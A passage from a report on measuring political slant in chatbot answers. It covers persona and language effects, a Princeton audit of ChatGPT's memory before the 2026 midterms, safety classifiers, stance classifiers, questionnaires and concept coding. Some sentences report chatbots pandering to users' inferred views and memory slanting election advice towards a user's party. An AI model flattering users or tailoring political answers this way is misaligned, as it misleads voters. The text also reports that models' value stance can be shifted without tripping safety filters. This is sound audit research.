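|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.90 | 7.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.31 | 2.35 | 6.88 |

An ordinary paraphrase shifted Mistral 7B's answers more than an explicit ideological label did. On the two largest models, the effects of the right-authoritarian label were much larger than those of any paraphrase. But most prompts in real products are much milder than these labels, and their effects could easily be about the same size as those of a paraphrase.

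Personas also changed models' answers without an added label. Business personas tended to move models towards the economic right, and history personas towards the left. The differences were concentrated in a few statements, such as those on regulating companies and selling drinking water, which is another reason to ask about many issues. However, some persona descriptions already contained political cues (one described a socialist historian), so occupation alone may not explain the differences.

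The language of the questions also affects the results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each, with no persona. GPT-3.5 was 4.8 points further to the economic right in French than in English, while the newer GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further to the left. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust shift. Four to five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed when the language changed from English, though some of those models were nearly tied. Of 13 robust shifts, 12 remained under independent translations, so the official translations don't explain the general pattern. Wording still affected individual results. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift between English and Spanish disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the questionnaire. A library with Spanish-speaking readers would need a separate baseline in Spanish.

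### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory

Users rarely write personas, but chatbots can infer a good deal about the people using them. In *AI Pandering*, language models simulated users with various political views who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. A Princeton team tested the effect on real accounts just before the US midterm elections, and the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary results.

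The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their party, ideology and voting intentions in a survey that the team did not share with ChatGPT. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension then sent election questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations to tailor new answers. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most.

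Two language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each received the four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. The analysis compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between answers given under the same setting, which served as each user's baseline. If a user's answers were rated 1 and 2 with memory and 0 and 1 without it, the average gap would be 1 both between settings and within each setting, so that user would add nothing to the measured effect.

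Across all users, the gap between settings exceeded ordinary variation by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Slant changed most on questions about news. Some individual changes were much larger. Turning memory on changed the rating from −1.5 to 0 for a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs. It changed the rating from 0 to −3 for a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

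The judges found only 2 such recommendations in 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The project found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and it suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a Nieman Lab article on the study, reports that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The true effect of personalisation may be larger than these figures, because even with memory off a model can often see the user's name, approximate location and usage data.

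An average effect this small is hard to detect. If the library's answers were independent of one another, 800 per prompt would give about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, and raising that to 80 per cent would require nearly 1,600. The Princeton design gained precision by comparing answers to the same question from the same account.

The pattern suits configurational analysis because a difference in emphasis is a difference in how much weight concepts get, and it can occur without any change in the advice. But the Princeton team inferred emphasis largely by elimination, after finding little difference in sources or tone, and did not code configurations. The Michigan ratings, for example, can't show whether the second answer gave democracy more weight, used the word in a different sense (perhaps limits on a president's power instead of majority rule),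 or listed more points in one candidate's favour. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to code the concepts in all four answers to that user's question.

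## Screening answers with keyword filters and safety classifiers

Coding the concepts in the library's 1,600 answers would take a long time, but many operators already run software that checks every answer almost instantly. Some use a keyword filter and others use a safety classifier, a model trained to detect text that falls in listed categories of harm. The library needs such a tool anyway to keep abuse out of its chatbot. Whether these tools would also detect a configuration shift depends on how they work.

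### Keyword filters

A keyword filter checks a text against a list of terms, and its designer has to decide what counts as a match. If the list contains "sex", a filter that looks for those three letters anywhere will block an answer about Essex. Matching only whole words avoids this, but the designer still has to decide whether "sex" counts as a whole word in "same-sex marriage".

Before matching, the filter usually normalises the text, rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It might change capitals to lower case, remove accents, and reduce "bombs" and "bombing" to "bomb". This catches more variants but also creates accidental matches. For example, the name Dick Cheney in lower case includes a word that appears on many keyword lists. The designer also sets a threshold, the number of matches needed to block a text. The strictest filters block after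 one match, while others count matches per hundred words or give some words more weight.

A keyword filter takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can check which word caused a block. It works well when the auditor knows what to look for. A filter listing "white genocide" would have caught the replies in May 2025 in which Grok used the phrase when asked about baseball. But someone would have had to think of the phrase beforehand, and the filter would also have blocked a reply explaining that the claim is false.

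In an older case, a crude word list removed a lot of harmless text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages used to train earlier language models. C4's makers had deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also used a model to estimate dialect, and found that the filter had deleted 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including legislative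 discussions of same-sex marriage.

A filter that flags any text containing a single listed word is more likely to flag long texts. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed about 30 million pages containing 42 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages kept. The same filter would probably flag more of the library's long old replies than its short new ones, even if only their length had changed.

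A better list would do less damage, but it would still detect only words. Politicians use the same moral words to mean different things, so even a list of political terms would miss many of the differences an auditor is looking for.

### How a safety classifier reaches a verdict

Developers of safety classifiers start with a taxonomy of harms. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a classifier for both users' inputs and models' outputs, with 14 categories adapted from a list by the industry group MLCommons, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate, self-harm and elections. The elections category covers false information about how and when to vote, but not political opinions. The previous version, Llama Guard 3, defined hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics" (quoted in Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*).

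The developers then train the model on examples labelled as safe or harmful. The number of examples ranges from 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma to 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, according to *TRACE* (2026). If the name of a group appears mostly in hateful examples, a classifier can learn to associate the name with hate. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes a remedy that uses sentences with a blank. Filling the blank with a demographic group made a sentence hateful, while filling it with an object such as "black blanket" made it safe. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1, on a measure that combines performance at all cut-offs.

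The classifier scores each new text. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. OpenAI's current classifier, omni-moderation, returns a score for each category and an overall flag. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the flag for a first decision and the scores for tasks such as sending texts to human reviewers.

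The operator can also set a cut-off above which a score counts as harmful. *openai moderation guardrail*, the guide to a tool built on OpenAI's classifier, gives a default of 0.5 and recommends a lower value for blocking borderline content. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a more formal method, the Youden index, which it defines as choosing the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful texts caught) and specificity (the share of harmless texts passed). Suppose a cut-off of 0.5 catches 80 per cent of harmful answers and passes 95 per cent of harmless ones, while 0.3 catches 90 per cent and passes 80 per cent. The index selects 0.5, because 175 is more than 170. But it does not account for how rare harmful answers are. If 100 answers in 10,000 are harmful, the 0.5 cut-off produces 80 correct flags and 495 false ones.

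Whether a classifier flags a borderline text depends partly on policy. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the Aegis-Guard classifier comes in two versions, one that treats content labelled "needs caution" as unsafe and another that treats it as safe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and lets the operator decide how to treat texts that receive it.

A classifier is slower than a word list but still cheap. OpenAI's is free, and Microsoft charged 40 cents per 1,000 calls, or 64 cents for the library's 1,600 answers, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial services in *Lost in Moderation*. A classifier's main advantage over a keyword filter is that it can use context. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four current language models to classify the 3,728 short texts in HateCheck, a test that includes harmless sentences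 resembling hateful ones. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless texts, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

### Harmless text that looks hateful

High overall accuracy can hide errors on particular kinds of text. One of Wang and Song's four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations described the words as a quotation. A chatbot answer that quotes an extremist slogan to criticise it could trigger the same mistake.

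Slurs that a community has reclaimed for its own use are even harder to classify. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and that members of the affected communities had labelled. The systems' agreement with those labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, partly because its developers designed it for conversations between users and chatbots rather than free-standing posts.

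The choice of cut-off can also create errors for one group. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) chose the cut-offs that gave each classifier its best overall result. With these cut-offs, Google's Perspective API, an older service now being retired, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. A typical false alarm began "Gay people are awesome". An overall score would not have revealed this problem. It did not appear in the results of the study that Becker and colleagues were replicating, so they attribute it to their cut-offs.

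Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test labels. HaloGuard's developers reviewed the errors that this classifier made on an English benchmark. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that correcting the labels cut the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 per cent, but its false alarm rate only from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent. The developers judged 97 per cent of the false alarms to be genuine errors. By contrast, *GLiGuard* (2026) argues that a notable share of its classifier's false alarms were defensible decisions about badly labelled texts. Both teams were judging their own product, though HaloGuard's developers counted most of the false alarms against it.

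### Hate without hateful words

Classifiers also miss hate that contains no slurs or threats. In tests that Hartmann and colleagues ran in 2024, the five services missed between 33 and 75 per cent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of mostly implicit hate. OpenAI's service missed the fewest and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of harmless texts. Google's missed almost as few but wrongly flagged 39 per cent of harmless texts.

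In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested classifiers on text closer to political argument. They took 4,745 hateful posts and used a language model to restate the hostile position through widely shared values, such as public safety. In one further version they replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and in another they also disguised the hostility. The table shows the percentage of texts that classifiers identified as hateful. GPT-5 mini is a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a classifier, and the last row comes from three people who checked 500 cases.

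| Classifier | Original post | Argued from values | Coded group name | Disguised hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of all 12 models | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| Human annotators | not tested | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

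The human results explain some of the decline, since the annotators did not find a hostile position in about a third of the most disguised texts. The classifiers still did much worse than the annotators. Politics and ideology was one of the two hardest subject areas, which Su and colleagues attribute to hostility that resembles ordinary policy debate. These figures count only misses, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100. Qwen3Guard's improvement on coded names is therefore hard to interpret, because it may have recognised the groups or just flagged vague wording.

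Su and colleagues think the classifiers fail because they do not infer the unstated steps of the argument. When the researchers added the missing premise to the most disguised texts, detection by Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, rose from 23.0 to 92.4 per cent. But the premise is usually a hostile claim about the group, so adding it also makes the text more overt, which weakens this evidence. Other methods may also help. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that a system of several cooperating models caught 75 per cent of implicit hate on average, compared with 42 to 59 per cent for ordinary prompting.

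Classifiers can also apply different meanings of "hate" to different groups. Wang and Song tested this with sentences that were identical except for the group named. Hy4 Preview, a model from Tencent, treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other six groups. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced this gap only to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and the gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

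Whoever writes the taxonomy fixes one meaning of hate, which resembles what Freeden calls decontestation. The classifier may then apply a different meaning. For example, all four of Wang and Song's models counted some abuse of individuals, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech, although HateCheck reserves the term for attacks on protected groups.

### Why a change in ranking passes both tools

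Safety classifiers are meant to catch hate, so missing disguised hate is a defect, but missing a configuration shift is not. Of the two earlier answers in favour of compulsory voting, one put an equal voice above freedom and the other put freedom first. Both are lawful political opinions that fall outside Llama Guard's 14 categories, so a safety classifier would be wrong to flag either.

Safety classifiers also judge single exchanges, while an audit for ideological shift has to compare sets of answers. The instructions in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tell the model to judge the last user query or the last assistant response, and Llama Guard judges one prompt, with or without its answer. Even a perfect classifier could therefore pass all 1,600 of the library's answers without revealing whether the new prompt had changed their politics. In *When Harmless Words Harm*, Zhang, Chen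 and colleagues (2025) scored answers partly by their core, adjacent and peripheral concepts. They reported that they could shift five models' value stance without triggering safety filters, which they judged by whether the models refused.

The scores can still give an auditor a little more information than the verdicts. If the average hate score rose from 0.02 under the library's old prompt to 0.06 under the new one, the increase would be worth investigating, even though every answer might remain well below the cut-off. It would not show which concept had gained weight, and it might not mean that the answers were more hostile, since OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag. The auditor would have to read the highest-scoring answers, whatever order the tools run in.

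Some classifiers also let operators define their own risk categories. *TRACE* lists NemotronGuard and GPTSafeGuard among them. The library could write a category such as "puts property rights before equality" and compare how often each prompt's answers fall into it. But the classifier would be labelling political concepts instead of screening for harm, and its accuracy on hate speech would be little evidence of its accuracy on those concepts. The library would need a codebook that defines property rights and equality, and human-coded answers to check the labels against.

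## Measuring positions with questionnaires and stance classifiers

Stance classification is one of three common ways to measure the positions in a model's answers. If the library's chatbot started to support a tax it used to oppose, a safety classifier would pass both the old and new answers, but a stance classifier would label the old ones "against" and the new ones "for".

| Method | What the model does | What produces the score | Typical result |
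|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chooses an answer such as "agree" to each statement | The questionnaire's scoring rule | A point on one or more axes, such as economic left to right |
| Stance classifier | Writes freely about an issue | A program that labels each text for or against a proposition | A rate or an average for each proposition |
| Slant rating | Writes freely about an issue | People or a language model judging how far the text favours one side | A rating, such as the −3 to +3 in the Princeton audit |

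### From labels to a score

A stance classifier needs a proposition as well as a text, because the same text can support one proposition and oppose another. An essay in favour of legal cannabis supports "cannabis should be legal" and opposes "the police should arrest people who smoke cannabis". The library's questions are open-ended, so its auditor would have to write a proposition for each one, and some answers would take no position on that proposition.

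In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built a stance classifier by giving a general-purpose language model the text, the issue and a description of six labels. "Only pro" means the text gives just the supporting side. "Mostly pro" means it overwhelmingly supports the issue but briefly mentions the other side. "Mostly con" and "only con" mirror these, a middle label covers neutral or ambivalent texts, and the sixth is for refusals.

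To check the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand and disagreed on only 14. The best of 13 models, Llama 3.1 70B, achieved a macro F1 score of 0.77 out of 1 against these labels. Macro F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. When the model made an error, it usually confused "only" with "mostly". Merging those labels raised the score to 0.88, and the model almost never mixed up pro and con texts.

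The direction of a stance is therefore more reliable than its strength. This matters for the library because its new prompt asks for shorter replies. A shorter reply may omit the sentence that acknowledges the other side, which would change its label from "mostly pro" to "only pro" even though the position is the same. Merging the two labels would avoid this.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) applies the same six labels to Swedish texts and turns the labels into scores. One example is a set of 77 texts that Grok 4.3 wrote on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender.

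| Label | Texts | Points per text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 11 | +2 | +22 |
| Mostly pro | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly con | 17 | −1 | −17 |
| Only con | 20 | −2 | −40 |
| Refusal | 3 | left out | none |

The points add up to −34. Dividing by the 74 texts that were not refusals gives −0.459, a mild lean against the proposal, while the other five models averaged +0.827. An auditor could instead report that 48 per cent of the texts were against the proposal, 16 per cent were for it, 32 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent were refusals. These rates keep some information that the average loses. An average of zero could come from 74 neutral texts or from 37 wholly supportive and 37 wholly opposed ones, and the chatbot's users would see very different answers in each case.

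The sign of this score depends on how the proposition is worded, so it is still not a left-right score. Grok's two scores on gender are both conservative, but one is negative and the other, on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, is +1.922. To combine them, an auditor has to decide which side of each proposition counts as right-wing and reverse the signs where necessary. This gives 0.459 and 1.922, an average of 1.19 towards the right. The decision is harder for other propositions in the Swedish study, such as a ban on all pornography, which some religious conservatives and some feminists support for different reasons.

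### What stance classifiers have found

Röttger and colleagues extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real requests to chatbots. They tested ten models on every issue with 1,000 of the templates. Even when the prompt didn't ask for a particular side, every model gave most of its answers the same label on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212.

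People often want this kind of consistency, since the issues include racism and domestic violence. Röttger and colleagues call it issue bias and distinguish it from political bias, which a researcher can establish only by comparing the answers with the positions of parties or voters. They could make this comparison for 20 issues, using votes by self-declared Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 away from Republicans. On some issues the models went further than either group. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, but all the models leaned clearly against it. The voters were volunteers on one website and the 20 issues may not be representative, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

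The Swedish study covered 107 propositions, most of them from three popular online voting guides, before the election of September 2026. Six models each carried out 77 writing tasks on every proposition, with neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt, producing 148,302 texts. Chalmers University of Technology, which led the work, summarised the result in the title of its announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

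With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, while Grok wrote mostly wholly supportive texts on 50. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models on two measures and found a different outlier on each. Grok had the lowest average correlation with the others (0.627), meaning it ranked the propositions most differently. GPT had the largest average difference in scores (0.426 on a scale from −2 to +2) because it hedged more. Grok differed from the others mainly on migration, crime and gender. For example, it scored +1.216 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.034.

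The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The distance measure also has a problem, because the voting guides place every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposition and never at zero. A model that always wrote neutral texts would therefore come out closest to the party with the mildest positions, which may partly explain GPT's near-tie between the Social Democrats and the Centre Party.

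The wording of the prompts may have affected the scores too. In Bruinsma and colleagues' example, the "neutral" prompt is a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which seems to invite support. That could help explain why no model produced a majority of opposing texts on any proposition, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading this result as general political support. They have not yet finished checking the classifier's labels against human coders. The classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than Llama 3.1 70B on Röttger and colleagues' hand-labelled answers, but those were in English.

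### What questionnaires have found

A questionnaire needs no classifier because the model chooses the answers itself. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values questionnaires, ten times each. Nearly all the models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the scores, unlike the personas and changes of language described earlier.

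The models' economic scores on the three questionnaires were closely correlated (0.91 to 0.92). But their scores on the Political Compass's social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation (0.03) with their authority scores on SapplyValues. The social scores correlated much more strongly with cultural progressivism, at a value the paper gives as 0.72 in one place and 0.64 in another. A model near the libertarian end of the Political Compass may therefore have progressive views on culture without being especially wary of state power. An auditor who found a shift on this axis would have to look at the individual statements before saying what had changed.

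Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether the questionnaire scores predict what models do in another task. The 26 models read the headlines and opening paragraphs of 1,063 news articles and rated each from far left (−3) to far right (+3). On average, they placed articles 0.26 points further left than reference ratings from organisations that monitor the media, and they recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones. The study found no statistically significant link between models' questionnaire scores and their rating errors, although one might be expected if the questionnaire captured a general outlook.

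This null result is weak evidence against a link, because the analysis covered only 26 models, with one data point each. A true correlation of 0.3 would have had only about a one in three chance of reaching significance. The relation between cultural progressivism and the gap in errors between far-right and far-left articles came fairly close to significance (p = 0.066). The reference ratings also described whole news outlets instead of individual articles, which would make any link harder to find. Still, the library could not assume that its chatbot would summarise the news with the same slant it showed on a questionnaire.

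#### The range around a default position

A single score also doesn't show how far a model will move from its default position on request. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable at a given time. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, similarly measured the range of positions that 27 models would express (the abstract says 28). They asked each model to write a short essay on every Political Compass statement, first without a persona and then as eight extreme characters, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the stance of more than 17,000 essays. On a sample of 248 essays that both researchers had judged, it agreed with them about the side taken in 90.3 per cent of cases.

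The share of the Political Compass that each model's positions covered ranged from 0.3 per cent for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 had almost the same default position, close to the centre of both axes, but GPT-4 covered 45.1 per cent of the space and DeepSeek-V2 only 5.6 per cent. A questionnaire given without personas would have made them look nearly identical. A low figure may reflect poor role-playing rather than a refusal to express other views. Most models had trouble with authoritarian positions and with positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

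#### Separating avoidance from bias

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue that many questionnaires exaggerate bias because they force models to agree or disagree. They let models respond freely to 105 political statements and had another language model sort the responses into four levels of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". They analysed these labels with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates properties of the questions and the respondents.

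The first stage models avoidance. In the standard form of the model they used, the probability that a model avoids a given statement is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements. The statement's b is the level of θ at which a model avoids it half the time, and a describes how sharply the probability of avoidance rises around that level. With a = 1 and b = 0, a model with θ = 0 avoids the statement 50 per cent of the time and a model with θ = 2 avoids it 88 per cent. The second stage uses only the remaining answers to estimate a left-right position. Unlike a fixed scale of points, it lets the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" count for more on some statements than on others.

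To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and of the small model Llama 3.2 1B. The original ChatGPT avoided 92.55 per cent of the statements and the original Llama 55.02 per cent, while the fine-tuned versions avoided between 0.42 and 12.56 per cent. When the original models did answer, they scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are much less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

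The finding about avoidance is stronger than the finding about balance, because a model can lie between two deliberately partisan versions of itself and still lean to one side. ChatGPT's position is also based on about 820 of its 11,025 answers. Both models are now old, and outright refusals made up only 0.9 per cent of texts in the Swedish study, though GPT's many neutral texts may be a less direct form of avoidance. The two stages would still suit the library's audit, because they would show whether a new prompt had changed the chatbot's positions or only how often it states them.

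### Rating slant instead of stance

Raters can judge an answer's slant without a specific proposition to compare it against, so they can assess answers that describe a debate without taking a side. Some researchers use ordinary users as raters. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. AI companies mostly use language models as raters, which is cheaper.

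OpenAI has GPT-5 Thinking grade ChatGPT's answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully than the other, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without a good reason. The first three were the most common. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this figure includes many conversations unrelated to politics.

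Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policies, and the other for one in favour of Republican policies. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. On 1,350 pairs across 150 topics, the even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, so the setups were not identical. Anthropic has continued to report on even-handedness for later models.

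When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human raters agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. The high agreement between the two models suggests that the grading is consistent, but both could make the same mistakes. The two models also interpreted some of the instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. They disagreed most over Llama 4.

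Grok's 96 per cent and the Swedish results, in which it stood out, come from different versions of the model and measure different things. In the Swedish study, too, Grok usually argued for either side when told to, following 93.2 per cent of the positive prompts and 97.0 per cent of the negative ones. But a model can write for both sides on request and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side. An auditor of the library's chatbot, whose users mostly ask neutral questions, would care more about that lean.

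### What a position leaves out

Positions are the right thing to measure for many purposes, because voters are most likely to ask where a party or a chatbot stands on an issue. The Local's *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (2026) reports that voting guides, which compare positions issue by issue, are among the main tools that help Swedes choose a party. Classifiers can label hundreds of thousands of texts, and people can check a sample of the labels. With suitable propositions, the library could use a classifier to score all 1,600 of its answers and compare any change with the noise floor.

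But a stance label discards the reasons for the stance, as in the case of the evening-class tax. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a text in favour of stricter penalties may emphasise victims, public order, state authority or inequality. All four versions would get the same label. Paired prompts could also miss a change of reasons. If the chatbot used to argue both sides of compulsory voting in terms of equality and now argues both in terms of freedom, the pair would be just as even-handed as before.

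Averaging positions on a single axis loses more information because moves in opposite directions partly cancel out, as they would have in the New York Times test of Grok. Scores on several axes keep such moves separate, although each score is still an average of positions. Sakhawat and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On SapplyValues, the tuned version was 4.00 points further left economically and 5.93 points more progressive, but also 0.66 points more favourable to authority. A single left-right score would have shown only a large move to the left. Across their 26 models, the four axes of 8Values also separated two groups of models more clearly than the two axes of the Political Compass did, though the gain was modest (0.42 against 0.34 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation).

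Frame ratings recover some of the reasons given for a position. A rater, human or machine, records which aspect of an issue a text emphasises, so the four arguments for stricter penalties would get four different labels. The ratings would also catch the change from equality to freedom in the arguments about compulsory voting. They would probably miss the earlier change from equal influence to equal duties, because both could be labelled "equality". To tell them apart, the rater has to record what the word means in each answer.

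## Coding the concepts in a model's answers

Coding means labelling the concepts in each answer according to written rules, so that an auditor can compare hundreds of answers without relying on an overall impression. For each answer, the coder, who can be a person or a language model, records which concepts appear, which one the argument depends on most, what each means in that answer, and how the answer connects them. The records for a set of answers make up that set's configuration.

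### Writing the codebook

The rules go in a codebook, a list of concepts with definitions and examples. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) shows that political scientists need one even for everyday words. One project counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests and another does not, so a coder who relied on the ordinary sense of "protest" would be wrong for one of the two. People disagree about even the ordinary sense of "liberty" or "equality", so the codebook has to give each rival meaning its own entry.

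The library's auditor could start from Freeden's core concepts. His lists for liberalism and socialism contain nine in total, including liberty, progress, equality and labour. The auditor would add others that matter to conservatives and nationalists, such as authority, tradition, property and the nation, and then list the meanings that theorists have distinguished for each concept. Next, the auditor would read perhaps 50 answers from each prompt and add any missing concepts or meanings to the codebook. Both prompts are needed because a codebook based only on the old prompt's answers might lack a concept that the new prompt introduced. The codebook should then stay fixed, because an entry added halfway through coding would make later answers look different from earlier ones.

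Halterman and Keith recommend giving every entry the same parts, so that both people and models can use it. An entry for the compulsory voting question might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | EQUAL INFLUENCE (a meaning of equality) |
| Definition | Equality means that all citizens have the same say over what governments do. |
| Clarification | Include "an equal voice" and complaints that politicians ignore the poor. |
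| Negative clarification | Exclude arguments that the law should ask the same of everyone. Use EQUAL DUTIES for those. |
| Positive example | "If only the rich vote, governments will listen only to the rich." |
| Negative example | "Nobody should be able to buy their way out of voting." This is EQUAL DUTIES. |

Each concept also needs an entry for other or unclear meanings, so that coders don't force an answer into a category that doesn't fit. Keeping the meanings under a shared heading also lets the auditor analyse liberty as one concept with several meanings or as several concepts, without first settling the old objection to Gallie. The codebook should not mark any concept as core or peripheral, since the auditor will infer that from the answers.

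### One answer coded in full

Suppose the library's chatbot gives this answer to the question of whether school should be compulsory until the age of 18:

> (1) Yes, because people are freer when they leave school able to choose between several kinds of work. (2) It also gives children from poor families the same chances as everyone else. (3) Some parents object that they have a right to decide how to bring up their children. (4) That right matters, but not when using it would leave a child unable to run their own life.

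A coder might record three concepts.

| Concept | Sentences | Whose view | Meaning | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 1, 4 | The answer's own | Having the abilities to choose how to live | Carries it |
| Equality | 2 | The answer's own | The same chances for rich and poor | Adds support |
| Parental authority | 3, 4 | The parents', then accepted within limits | Deciding how to bring up one's children | Gives way to liberty |

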